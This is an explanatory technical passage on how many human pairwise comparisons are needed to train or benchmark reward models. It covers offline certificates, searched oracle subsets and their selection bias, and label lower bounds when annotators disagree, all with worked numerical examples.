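Transitivity cannot be used to infer one comparison from others in a pool like Zhao and Jun's, where each prompt has only two responses. Such inferences need a different assumption, and the simplest is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward of a response x is then r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of the response's features and the weights w are the same for every prompt.

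Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity. Response A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and B scores 1 and 2. If the annotator prefers A, then 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, so brevity has less than twice the weight of accuracy. On a graph of possible weights, this answer leaves only the points on one side of a line through the origin, a region called a half-space (in two dimensions, a half-plane). A second answer might show that brevity has more than half the weight of accuracy. The weights then lie in a wedge between two lines, and the annotator no longer needs to answer any comparison whose line falls outside the wedge.

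1,000 candidate comparisons give 1,000 such lines. If the lines all point in different directions, they cut the graph into 2,000 wedges, and all the weights in a wedge give the same 1,000 winners. Two lines bound the wedge that contains the true weights, so the offline optimum for determining the winner of every pair is 2 comparisons.

Someone who doesn't know the weights can find the wedge with 11 comparisons. The first answer leaves 1,000 wedges, side by side in order of angle. Asking about the middle line each time halves the number, so ten more answers are enough. No strategy can guarantee finding the wedge with fewer than 11, since ten answers can distinguish only 1,024 cases. Using 11 comparisons saves 98.9% compared with labelling the whole pool, but it is 5.5 times the offline optimum.

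The offline optimum depends heavily on the assumption about features. Forty-five responses to one prompt form 990 pairs. If each response has two features, two comparisons can prove the whole ranking. Without the assumption, the proof takes all 44 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. A benchmark therefore has to state what the method that chooses comparisons may assume.

More features make both the proof and the search longer. In general position, meaning that the boundaries don't line up in any special way, n comparisons with d features divide the possible weights into

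2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 1,000 comparisons and three features, that is 999,002 regions. They have about four sides each on average, and the online floor is 20. With ten features, the average region has about 18 sides and the floor is 73.

*Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (Kumar, Singla and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a region picked at random, the number of comparisons in the shortest proof grows in proportion to d, while active selection needs a number proportional to d log n and random selection a number proportional to n. In the worst case, all three grow in proportion to n. With three features, for example, 1,000 planes can all border a single narrow cone. If the true weights lie inside it, the proof needs every comparison, so the offline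 optimum is the entire pool. The offline optimum is also the entire pool when the planes are in general position and there are at least as many features as comparisons, because no answer then implies any other.

### Computing the smallest certificate

When each question is a single comparison, the certificate is fairly easy to compute. The procedure starts with the true answers to the whole pool and goes through the comparisons one at a time, checking whether the other remaining answers already force the winner of that comparison. If they do, it discards the comparison for good. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints, can check this quickly. The comparisons left are the sides of the true region, and they form the smallest certificate. A pool of 1,000 takes 1,000 small calculations.

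The problem becomes harder when one question yields several constraints. An annotator who picks the best of four responses provides three constraints, and those from different questions may overlap. The task is then to choose the fewest questions that together supply every necessary constraint, a standard problem called set cover.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest set of demonstrations needed to teach a learner that imitates a teacher's choices. In one example, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but a teacher who knows how the learner reasons can convey the rule by showing the right choice on two of them. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general,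 like finding the optimum for matching markets, but the paper gives an approximation whose guarantee weakens only logarithmically with the number of choices.

The usual approximation is a greedy method that always takes the question supplying the most constraints still missing. Suppose a proof needs six constraints. Question P supplies the first three, Q supplies the last three, and R supplies two from each group. The greedy method starts with R because it supplies four, but then still needs both P and Q. It uses three questions when P and Q would have been enough.

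*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applies this method to a problem close to reward modelling: inferring a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour instead of comparisons. Each demonstrated action implies that its long-run reward is at least as high as that of every alternative, and with linear rewards each such inequality is a half-space constraint. The algorithm computes all the constraints implied by the best behaviour, removes the redundant ones by linear programming, and greedily picks demonstrations that cover the rest.

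They tested the new algorithm on small simulated grids, where an agent moves from cell to cell. It selected 17.2 demonstrated actions on average and took about a second. An earlier method, designed instead to shrink the volume of possible rewards, selected 8.5 even at its most precise setting and took nearly three hours. Those 8.5 were too few, because an agent that learned from them chose wrongly in 19% of situations, compared with 0.7% for the new algorithm. Using the lower figure as the optimum would have made every active learner look about twice as wasteful as it was.

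Brown and Niekum's theoretical guarantee needs correcting before anyone uses the algorithm as a benchmark. They state that the algorithm gives a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the minimum number of demonstrations, with a one-line proof that cites earlier work on greedy algorithms. That bound applies to a different problem, in which the number of choices is fixed and the aim is to cover as much as possible. There, the greedy method covers at least 63% of what the best selection of the same size would cover. For the smallest complete cover, the standard guarantee is that the greedy method uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum number of demonstrations, where k is the largest number of constraints that one demonstration supplies. This factor is about 2.9 for k = 10 and grows with k.

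The error matters because Brown and Niekum propose the algorithm as a benchmark for active learners and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously compared active learners with optimal queries. They describe the result as a lower bound on the number of queries. But a greedy solution can use more queries than the true minimum, so an active learner could in principle use fewer queries than the greedy solution, and one that matches it isn't necessarily optimal.

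The benchmark was still informative in practice. An experiment on 100 random grids compared three active strategies with random queries and with the greedy sequence, measuring after each query how much reward the learned behaviour lost. A strategy that chose queries where the learner was most unsure of the right action did no better than random. Another, which chose queries where the learner might plausibly lose the most reward, came close to the greedy sequence. Comparison with random queries alone would have shown that the second strategy was better than random, but not that it had little room left for improvement.

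### The price of not knowing

The offline optimum can also mislead if a reader treats it as a goal that a good method should reach. Binary insertion may use 474 more comparisons than the optimum to rank a hundred responses, but any strategy must use at least 426 more in the worst case. Binary insertion therefore accounts for at most 48 of the 474 extra comparisons, about a tenth. The rest are needed because the ranking isn't known beforehand, which also explains the entire gap between 2 and 11 in the example with two features.

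99 answers can prove a ranking that takes 525 to find, because the person who computes the certificate already knows the ranking and asks only about neighbours in it. The answers alone can distinguish at most 2⁹⁹ cases, and there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders. The rest of the information comes from the choice of pairs, since a list of neighbours already contains nearly all the information about the order.

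Learning theorists call the same quantity the teaching dimension. A teacher who knows the answer picks examples for a learner, who rules out every hypothesis that conflicts with them. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) uses "proof" for the smallest set of examples that leaves only the truth, and defines the teaching dimension as the size of the largest proof over all possible truths. For rankings of n responses, every truth has a proof of size n − 1. With three or more features, the size can vary widely from one truth to another, so a benchmark should use the proof size for the truth at hand.

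The definition in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) is closer to reward modelling. A set of labelled examples is sufficient when all the hypotheses consistent with them agree on everything in the pool. The learner has to identify only the winner of every pair, not the exact weights.

Kumar and colleagues note that an active learner needs at least as many examples as a teacher, and their results show that the gap is typically a factor of order log n. An active method that needs ten times as many comparisons as the offline optimum on a pool of 1,000 could therefore be close to the best possible. Needing ten times the online floor would be much harder to justify.

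### Being right before having proof

These lower bounds apply only to strategies that prove their results. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman) distinguishes the number of labels needed to find a good answer from the number needed to find one and verify that it is good.

Their example is a learner that has to find an interval between 0 and 1, where points inside it have a positive label and all others a negative one. The learner may be wrong about at most 1% of points. If the interval is empty, a learner that assumes so until it sees a positive label is right before seeing any labels. To verify that it is right, it must rule out a short interval anywhere on the line, which means checking a good share of 100 small segments. If the interval has a length of 0.2, randomly chosen points hit it after about five labels on average, and two binary searches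 of roughly seven labels each then locate its ends.

Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of learning problems with exact labels, active learning eventually needs far fewer labels than random sampling to reach a given accuracy. This includes many problems where researchers had thought active learning gave no advantage, because they were counting the labels needed to verify that accuracy.

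In the two-feature example, active selection saves much less if the developers can accept 2% of the pairs being undecided. Labelling the 1,000 comparisons in random order takes 667 labels on average before both sides of the true wedge have been labelled, compared with 11 for the best active strategy. But 100 random labels already settle about 982 of the 1,000 winners, and the active strategy needs seven labels to do as well. The advantage of active selection therefore falls from a factor of about 60 to about 14.

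Rankings show the same effect. Proving the exact order of 50 paintings by random sampling would take about 1,200 of the 1,225 pairs on average, because the sample must include every pair of paintings that are next to each other in the ranking. But in the pilot for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, half of the pairs were enough for a rank correlation of 0.986.

A method can also use fewer human comparisons than the online floor by getting some answers from another source. Park and colleagues needed 467 human comparisons for 100 images because they used CLIP for the others. Any method that proves the full order from human answers alone needs at least 525 in the worst case. The resulting order may be very good, but the human answers don't prove it.

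Developers of reward models seldom need to certify a result. They usually test a model on held-out comparisons, and a model that starts with good parameters may predict most of those correctly after very few labels. The offline optimum is then a reference point that a method could beat. It limits only strategies that must certify their results.

### Where the all-pairs baseline is useful

The all-pairs baseline is useful because it depends only on the size of the pool, so a team can calculate it before buying any labels, whereas calculating the offline optimum requires the true preferences. It is also an upper bound on the number of labels needed when answers are exact, because labelling every pair once determines the best response, the full ranking and the winner of every pair, even if the preferences are not transitive. If no comparison's result can be inferred from the others, the baseline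 equals the offline optimum.

Complete data are also valuable for testing methods that use fewer comparisons. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) calls a complete set of comparisons the best choice for almost all applications if cost doesn't matter, but says that most of the comparisons do little to improve the ratings. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines the common shortcut of ranking language models by comparing each one only with a single reference model. For 22 models and 750 prompts, the shortcut takes 16,500 comparisons per automated judge, and all pairs take 173,250. The study collected the full set with five judges to produce a "gold" ranking for measuring the shortcut's error.

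A complete set of comparisons also lets researchers replay a selection method. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), about 300 participants compared every pair of the publication venues they had selected. The study then compared the order in which its algorithm had asked the questions with random orders of the same answers. The algorithm's order approached the final ranking sooner and predicted the unused answers better. This is a much stronger result than a percentage saved, and it required participants to compare every pair.

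For small pools, a team may actually label every pair. Four responses have six pairs, and binary insertion needs up to five comparisons, so it saves at least one label that the team would otherwise have bought. For larger pools, labelling every pair soon requires more labels than any team would buy. Suppose a team ranks 100 responses by binary insertion, then generates 100 more and ranks all 200. Its saving against all pairs rises from 88% to 93%, although the number of labels it may have to buy rises from 573 to 1,345.

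## Approximating the optimum for a neural reward model

In the example with accuracy and brevity, two labels could settle a thousand comparisons because the reward had only two weights. A neural reward model has millions or billions of weights and can fit almost any set of labels, so the labels collected so far hardly ever determine the winner of another pair. The smallest certificate is then the entire pool, which makes the offline optimum useless as a benchmark. Zhao and Jun could prove a bound on the number of labels needed for a particular pool only because they assumed a linear reward.

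In practice, a neural reward model predicts many unlabelled pairs correctly, because training settles on one of the many settings that fit. Which one it reaches depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the order of the training data. *Training* ten reward models on the same preferences, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that the variance in the reward of a given response was above 4 on average, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2. Some of that is harmless, since each model has its own arbitrary zero point. Test scores are a better guide. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a spread of about 1.1 points across five training seeds on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and 7.2 points in one of its categories. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.)

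Measuring how useful a set of labels is to such a model therefore requires training on it. Instead of computing the offline optimum, researchers usually search a fully labeled pool for the subset, or the order, that gives the best performance on held-out data for a given budget. They call the subset or order they find an oracle. It measures how good a model a fixed number of labels could produce, rather than how few labels would prove the result.

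### Simulated annealing over labelling orders

The method comes from research on classifiers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms*, searched for the best order in which to label examples, in batches of 20 or 25. They trained the model after each batch and scored each order by the model's average performance across all batches, so an order scores higher if it improves the model early. There may not be a single order that is best at every budget. They give an example in which the best two points to label aren't both among the best three.

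One of their tasks has about 10⁶⁷⁸ possible orders. They therefore use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse in its early stages so that it doesn't get stuck:

1. Start with a random order.
2. Propose a small change. Half the time, swap two examples from different batches. Otherwise, replace an example in the order with one that the order leaves out.
3. Retrain the model batch by batch and score the new order on a validation set.
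4. Keep the new order if it scores higher. If it scores lower by d at step t, keep it with probability exp(−0.1 × t × d).
5. After 25,000 steps, return to the best order found and spend another 5,000 steps accepting only improvements.

An order that scores 0.01 lower has a 37% chance of acceptance at step 1,000 and less than 1% at step 5,000. With 12 batches, the 30,000 steps require 360,000 training runs, so the models and pools had to be small.

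| Task | Pool | Labels chosen | Random order | Best practical method | Searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying clothing images | 2,000 | 300 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| Classifying requests about alarms | 800 | 160 | 0.816 | 0.858 | 0.887 |
| Tagging words in restaurant queries | 1,000 | 250 | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.839 |

The image scores are accuracy, and the scores for the two language tasks are F1, which combines precision and recall. All come from a test set that the search didn't use.

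On the images, none of the active methods beat random selection, but the search found an order 6.3 points better than random. The choice of images therefore mattered, which a comparison with random selection alone might not have shown. The best practical method covered 59% of the distance from random to the searched order on the alarm requests, and 28% on the restaurant queries.

### Transfer to other seeds and architectures

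Each search used one seed, and the order it found was scored by training with that same seed. Performance tended to fall when Zhou and colleagues trained on that order with a different seed. They conclude that a selection method should account for the particular model it is choosing for. Such a method would be of limited use to a team buying human comparisons, which will probably want to train several models on the same labels.

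Searched orders transferred fairly well between architectures. For the alarm requests, each of four quite different architectures, from a simple average of word vectors to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was used to search for orders and then trained on the orders found with the others. A searched order always did better than a random one. With one exception, it also did at least as well as the order that the best practical method chose for the same source architecture.

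The searched orders for different architectures transferred better than the practical methods' orders, even though they had fewer examples in common. A pool evidently contains many good subsets. By contrast, a ranking has only one smallest set of comparisons that proves its order. A method may do just as well as the search without picking any of the same comparisons, so a benchmark should compare performance and ignore overlap.

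The practical methods favoured unusual examples, such as very short requests, whereas the searched orders kept close to the mix of inputs in the test data. This difference led Zhou and colleagues to make the practical methods match the mix in the pool, which raised the methods' scores by 2.95% on average.

### A greedy oracle

In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) wanted to repeat every experiment 50 times on images, text and tabular data, and annealing would have taken too much compute. Their oracle builds the labelled set one example at a time. At each step it draws 20 unlabelled examples at random, looks up their labels, and retrains the classifier 20 times, each time with a different one of them added to the labelled set. It keeps the example that gives the highest test accuracy.

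If none of the 20 raises the accuracy, the oracle uses margin sampling, the best practical method overall in their benchmark. Margin sampling picks the example whose two most likely classes, according to the classifier, are closest in probability. For a reward model, this would be the pair with a predicted win probability nearest to 50%. A budget of 400 labels takes about 8,000 short training runs.

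The oracle's advantage over the best practical method averaged 5% and varied a good deal between datasets. These are average accuracies over the whole budget, with methods choosing one label at a time:

| Dataset | Random | Best practical method | Greedy oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about alarms | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 images, preprocessed by a fixed network | 0.613 | 0.668 | 0.749 |
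| DNA splice sites, preprocessed by a fixed network | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.678 |

In the last row, a practical method beat the oracle. On a preprocessed version of the digits, even random selection in batches of five scored 0.476, against the oracle's 0.436. Werner and colleagues don't know why. They call the oracle "suitable as an upper bound", which these results contradict. For the two largest image tasks, which had budgets of 10,000 labels, they ran the oracle only up to 2,000 labels and extrapolated its curve over the remaining 8,000.

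A greedy search can also miss the best set because the best next example may not belong to it. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (Mussmann, 2026) proves that greedy selection for linear regression comes within a constant factor of the best achievable risk, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

A more serious problem is that the oracle chooses examples by their effect on the test set and is then evaluated on the same test set. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and Schmidt-Thieme, 2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, reports that the oracle was "overfitting on the test set" and that its performance stagnated or fell in later steps. Their remedy was the fallback to margin sampling, which gives the oracle a sensible way to choose when the search fails. Every other choice still depends on the test set.

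### Faster searches

*BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole batches. Ten selection strategies each propose ten batches, and the oracle tries all 100 and keeps the one with the highest test accuracy. To save time, it retrains only the network's last layer. On a dataset of textures, choosing all the batches this way took 22 minutes, compared with 2 hours 46 minutes for the greedy oracle and over 62 hours for annealing at the recommended settings.

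Given the same computing time, the new oracle matched or beat both older ones on the four datasets tested. Its lead over practical methods was largest on tasks with many classes. Early in labelling ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random selection averaged 50.0%, the best practical method 53.0% and the oracle 56.9%. Late in labelling CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 91.9%, 94.2% and 95.1%. The oracle also did well on four text datasets.

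These results are for classifiers in which only the last layer is trained, both during the search and afterwards. A reward model built that way would be linear in fixed features. Training only the last layer makes the search feasible for a large model, but the chosen labels may not be equally good when the whole network is trained.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses derivatives instead of trial and error to choose the training set. It starts with a random set and estimates, for each available example, how slightly increasing that example's weight during training would change the final loss. It then adjusts the set accordingly and repeats. Each round of training gives an estimate for every available example, whereas a round of annealing tests only one swap.

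### Searches on preference data

The closest work on human comparisons scores each recorded label instead of searching over whole sets. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model on about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries and estimated how much each comparison had helped or harmed the model's predictions on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the most harmful comparisons and retrained the model from its original starting point.

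Removing 10% of the comparisons raised accuracy by 1.5% on a separate test set of 1,000 pairs. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and it is slightly overstated because 10% was the best of several fractions tried. Removing the 30% that a simpler score rated most helpful had a much larger effect, leaving the reward model no better than chance. Both removals were chosen using the labels.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used several models to pick the hardest 10% of a preference dataset, and the reward models trained on these selections performed about equally well. This suggests that difficult comparisons are difficult for most models, but it doesn't show whether a set found by searching with one reward model would suit another.

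### The best of a hundred

The subset that scores highest in a search owes part of its score to luck. Suppose 100 subsets are equally good, but chance makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best subset will look about 1.25 points better than average. The best of ten would look about 0.8 points better, and the best of 10,000 about 1.9. Searching more subsets therefore increases the measured gap even when all the subsets are equally good.

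Half a point may be too low for a reward model. If the 1.1 points that Melikidze and colleagues report is a standard deviation, the best of 100 equally good subsets would look 2.8 points better than it is. Small test sets add to the problem. The oracle in *Learning Objective-Specific Active Learning Strategies with Attentive Neural Processes* (2023) picks examples by their effect on 200 test points and is scored on the same 200, where one extra correct answer adds half a point.

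The same bias complicates a result for the batch oracle. When Huseljic and colleagues raised the number of candidate batches from 10 to 100 on CIFAR-10, the oracle's average accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.7%. Some of the extra batches were probably better, but the highest of 100 noisy scores would exceed the highest of 10 anyway, and the oracle uses the same test data to select batches and report accuracy.

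### Removing the luck

Luck with the held-out data is the easiest kind of luck to remove. The search should use one set of held-out comparisons, and the reported results should come from another, preferably with different prompts. Zhou and colleagues did this with 4,000 examples in each set for two of their tasks and 3,000 for the third, and the orders found by their search kept their advantage on the second set.

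A separate test set doesn't remove luck with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a language model, repeated the same training with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar for a finite test set. The remedy is to retrain on the chosen subset with seeds that the search never used, and to average the results. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.25 points. For a fair comparison, the results for random subsets need to be averaged over new seeds in the same way.

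Human preferences add luck in how the annotators happened to answer. Suppose a pool has 1,000 comparisons, each with one label that has a 25% chance of disagreeing with the majority. A random subset of 100 will include about 25 minority labels. A search that uses the labels can avoid minority labels entirely, because about 750 comparisons have majority labels. If new annotators labeled the 100 comparisons it selected, about 25 of the new labels would disagree with the majority, and much of the subset's advantage over a random one might disappear.

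Removing bad labels improves a dataset that a team already owns, which is what Fein and Aranguiz-Dias set out to do. A team deciding which comparisons to buy can't remove bad labels this way, because it has to choose each pair before it sees the answer. A benchmark for active selection should therefore collect fresh labels for the chosen pairs and train on those. At $1.30 per label, 100 labels would cost $130.

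These corrections can change how good a practical method looks. In an invented example, random selection gives 70% accuracy and a searched subset gives 74% on the data used for the search. The subset's score falls to 73.2% on new held-out comparisons, to 72% when the seeds are also new, and to 71% when the labels are new too. A practical method that scores 70.8% closes a fifth of the gap between random selection and the searched subset before the corrections, and four-fifths after them.

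### What a searched set establishes

The 71% in this example shows that a model can reach at least that accuracy with that many labels if someone who knows the recorded labels chooses the comparisons, but a method without this knowledge might not be able to do the same. Huseljic and colleagues divide the gap between an oracle and practical methods into a part that better methods could close and a part that comes purely from seeing the labels, and say that nobody yet has a principled way to separate the two.

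The 71% is also not an upper bound, since the search may have missed a better subset. When Huseljic and colleagues cut annealing to about 1% of its recommended steps to match their own oracle's running time, it barely beat random selection. Almost any practical method would look close to optimal compared with this shortened search. A benchmark should therefore report how long the search ran and whether the score was still rising when it stopped.

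A practical method can beat a searched set, as happened on the DNA data. The labels chosen by that method are then the better reference. Huseljic and colleagues recommend adding each new method to the strategies that propose batches for their oracle, so the oracle can improve as new methods do.

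## What the optimum becomes when answers are noisy

A searched subset loses part of its advantage when new annotators answer the same comparisons, because people disagree. Disagreement also undermines the offline optimum. If 60% of people prefer B to C, a single label will favour C 40% of the time. More labels make the majority clearer, but as with noisy interviews, no finite number of them is a certificate in the strict sense.

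A usable benchmark therefore has to allow a small probability of error, δ. The person computing it still knows the true preferences, but must now request each comparison repeatedly, until the answers would be enough to convince someone else with error probability at most δ.

### How many labels settle one comparison

The minimum for a single pair follows from a result that Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) proved in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly samples from options with random payoffs. Here the option is a comparison and the payoff is a label.

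Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and δ is 5%. Now imagine a second population in which slightly less than half prefer A. A reliable strategy must name A at least 95% of the time in the first population and at most 5% of the time in the second. The strategy sees only labels, so the labels must provide enough evidence to tell the two populations apart. When a proportion p of people prefer A, the average evidence per label is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even split:

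D(p) = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

The total evidence has to be at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 0.05, so the expected number of labels is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) / D(p).

| Share who prefer the better response | Evidence per label | Expected labels, at least | Cost at $1.30 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 5.8 | $7 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 16.2 | $21 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 105.3 | $137 |
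| 55% | 0.0050 | 423 | $550 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 10,600 | $13,800 |

Rounded up to whole labels, the first three rows are 6, 17 and 106. Near an even split, the evidence per label is roughly 2(p − 0.5)², so halving the majority's margin quadruples the number of labels needed. An exact tie would need infinitely many. The figures are too low because they use 2.12, a simplification of the exact requirement of 2.65, which would raise 105 to 132.

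Many of these labels are needed because the team doesn't know how close the split is. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast their problem with one Wald studied in 1945, in which the tester knows the two possibilities exactly. If a team knew that the split was 60–40 but not which response was favored, it could stop as soon as one response was eight labels ahead. That would take 37 labels on average, with an error rate below 4%. But the same rule would often be wrong for a 51–49 split, so a team that needs a reliable answer for every pair can't use it.

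### Ranking ten responses

Suppose ten responses have a definite majority ranking, and 60% of people agree with it on each pair of neighbours. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) studies ranking from independent answers when the only link between comparisons is that the majority's preferences are transitive, an assumption known as weak stochastic transitivity.

As with exact answers, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes only the comparison between them, so labels for other pairs can't help establish which of the two ranks higher. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs therefore needs at least 105.3 labels on average. The total is 948 labels, 21 times the 45 it takes to label every pair once.

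With exact answers, the all-pairs baseline always had enough labels to establish the ranking, but with noisy answers it has far too few. The 45 labels include one for each of the nine pairs of neighbours, and the chance that all nine agree with the majority is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. A researcher could report that a method with 30 labels uses a third fewer than this baseline, although neither number is close to enough to establish the ranking.

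A simple strategy would need more than 948 labels, because that figure allows each pair the full 5% chance of error. A team that tested the nine pairs separately and divided the 5% equally among them would need at least 214 labels per pair, or about 1,930 in total.

### The oracle allocation

Zhao and Jun replace the smallest certificate with the best way to divide a labelling budget. They assume Bradley-Terry labels and linear rewards, so a comparison with features z has a reward gap of z · θ*, where θ* is the vector of true weights. The sign of the gap determines which response is better, and the goal is to get every sign right with probability at least 1 − δ.

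To find the ideal division, they first suppose that θ* is known. Let λ be the proportions in which the labels go to the different comparisons. The average Fisher information per label is then

H(λ) = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) z zᵀ,

where p_z is the probability that the first response in comparison z wins. With N labels, the variance of the estimated gap for a comparison z is about zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / N. A team can trust the sign of the gap once the standard error, the square root of this variance, is small relative to the gap itself. Large gaps can therefore tolerate imprecise estimates. This leads to the design objective:

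ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [ zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z · θ*)² ]

For a given division, the maximum is at the comparison whose sign is hardest to establish. The minimum is over all possible divisions, and the division that achieves it is the oracle allocation. It takes roughly ρ* labels for every gap to be at least one standard error from zero, and four times as many for every gap to be at least two.

Because all the comparisons depend on the same weights, the oracle allocation may use comparisons that an exact certificate would never include. Suppose three responses rank in the order A, B, C, with 60% agreement on each neighbouring pair. Comparing A with C adds nothing to the other two comparisons if answers are exact, but under the Bradley-Terry model it provides evidence about the sum of the two gaps. The best allocation gives this comparison about 14% of the labels, which lowers ρ* from 50.7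 to 48.1. The gain here is 5%, but it can be much larger when hundreds of comparisons share a few features.

### A hundred comparisons with one near-tie

Zhao and Jun illustrate the objective with what they call the canonical instance, in which each comparison depends on its own feature, so it provides no information about the others. For example, 99 of 100 comparisons might have a reward gap of 1, and the last a gap of 0.1. About 73% of people would prefer the better response in each of the 99, compared with 52.5% in the last.

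In this case, each comparison contributes 1/(p(1 − p) × gap²) to ρ*. The contribution is 5.09 for each of the 99 ordinary comparisons and 401 for the near-tie, so ρ* is about 905. The oracle allocation divides labels in proportion to these contributions, so the near-tie gets 44% of the budget and each of the others gets about 0.56%.

Dividing the labels equally gives the near-tie only 1% of the budget. The objective rises to 401/0.01, or about 40,100, because the near-tie still needs more labels after the other comparisons have more than enough. Equal division therefore takes 44 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

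### A lower bound for every strategy

An allocation that looks good under one objective might still be far from the best possible, so Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. It generalises the argument for one pair. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) describes the basic idea as moving the true parameters until a different behaviour is expected of the algorithm, and choosing the most economical such move. Here, the move has to reverse the preference in at least one comparison. Any strategy that is reliable for all possible weights must collect enough evidence to rule out the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth:

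T* = min over λ of max over θ of 1 / Σ λ_z D(p*_z, p_z)

The maximum is over all weights θ that reverse at least one preference, and D(p*_z, p_z) is the average evidence per label for the true weights against θ. The expected number of labels is at least T* × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

For the 100 comparisons, T* is about 1,693. With δ at 5%, the minimum is therefore about 3,590 labels, with 1,698 for the near-tie and 19 for each of the others. Dividing labels equally would take about 170,000, because every comparison would get as many as the near-tie. Labelling the whole pool once would take 100 labels.

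Zhao and Jun prove that T* ≥ 8κρ*, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap in the pool. In the example, the largest gap is 1, so κ is 0.197 and T* must be at least 1.57 times ρ*, or 1,423. Its true value is 1,693, about 19% higher. They use this inequality to show that the main term in their algorithm's label count is within a constant factor of the lower bound.

The constant gets worse as the largest reward gap grows, so the result requires bounded logits (in this model, the logit is the reward gap). The factor 1/(8κ) is 0.64 for a gap of 1 and 2.8 for a gap of 3, where 95% of people agree. For a gap of 5, where 99.3% agree, it is almost 19.

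Part of the problem is ρ* itself. For comparisons with independent features, the contribution to ρ* falls from 5.1 at 73% agreement to 2.3 at 92%, then rises to 6.0 at 99.3%. By this measure, a nearly unanimous comparison is harder than one on which about a quarter of people disagree, because nearly unanimous labels quickly reveal the sign of a gap but are a poor guide to its exact size. The corresponding contributions to T* fall steadily, from 9.0 to 2.5 to 1.5, so T* is the better measure for a pool with many one-sided comparisons.

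### Designs that ignore the size of the gap

Many active methods for reward models borrow their objectives from classical experimental design. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region that plausibly contains the weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted gap. Zhao and Jun point out that both depend only on the widths of the confidence intervals and ignore whether an interval includes zero. The winner of a comparison is settled only when the interval for its gap excludes zero, however wide that interval is.

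In the example with 100 comparisons, D-optimal design divides the labels equally, so its objective is 40,100, against 905 for the oracle. A common variant that always labels the comparison with the widest interval under the fitted logistic model does slightly worse, with an objective of about 50,800. Labels that split nearly evenly are more informative about the gap, so the near-tie's interval shrinks faster and the near-tie gets only 0.8% of the budget.

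More generally, Zhao and Jun show that with d comparisons of this kind and a near-tie with a gap of ε, the number of labels the widest-interval rule needs grows as d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number their own greedy rule needs grows only as d + 1/ε².

The classical designs are poor approximations to the optimum when the goal is to identify the winner of every pair. They can still be useful for estimating the weights or the gaps accurately, and a developer who trains a language model on the scores may care about the size of a gap as well as its sign.

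### Estimating the allocation from the answers

The oracle allocation depends on θ*, which a team buying labels doesn't know, so Zhao and Jun's first algorithm estimates it in rounds. After a warm-up that spreads labels according to a G-optimal design, the algorithm computes in each round the best division of labels among the comparisons whose winners are still uncertain, buys those labels and refits the model. It then removes any comparison whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold for the next round. Comparisons with large gaps are removed early, which leaves more of the budget for near-ties.

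At the end, the algorithm collects a second set of labels for all the comparisons it chose in the main rounds and fits the final model only to this second set. This is necessary because the confidence interval in the proof is valid only if the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the labels used to fit the model. It doubles the number of labels needed for the main rounds.

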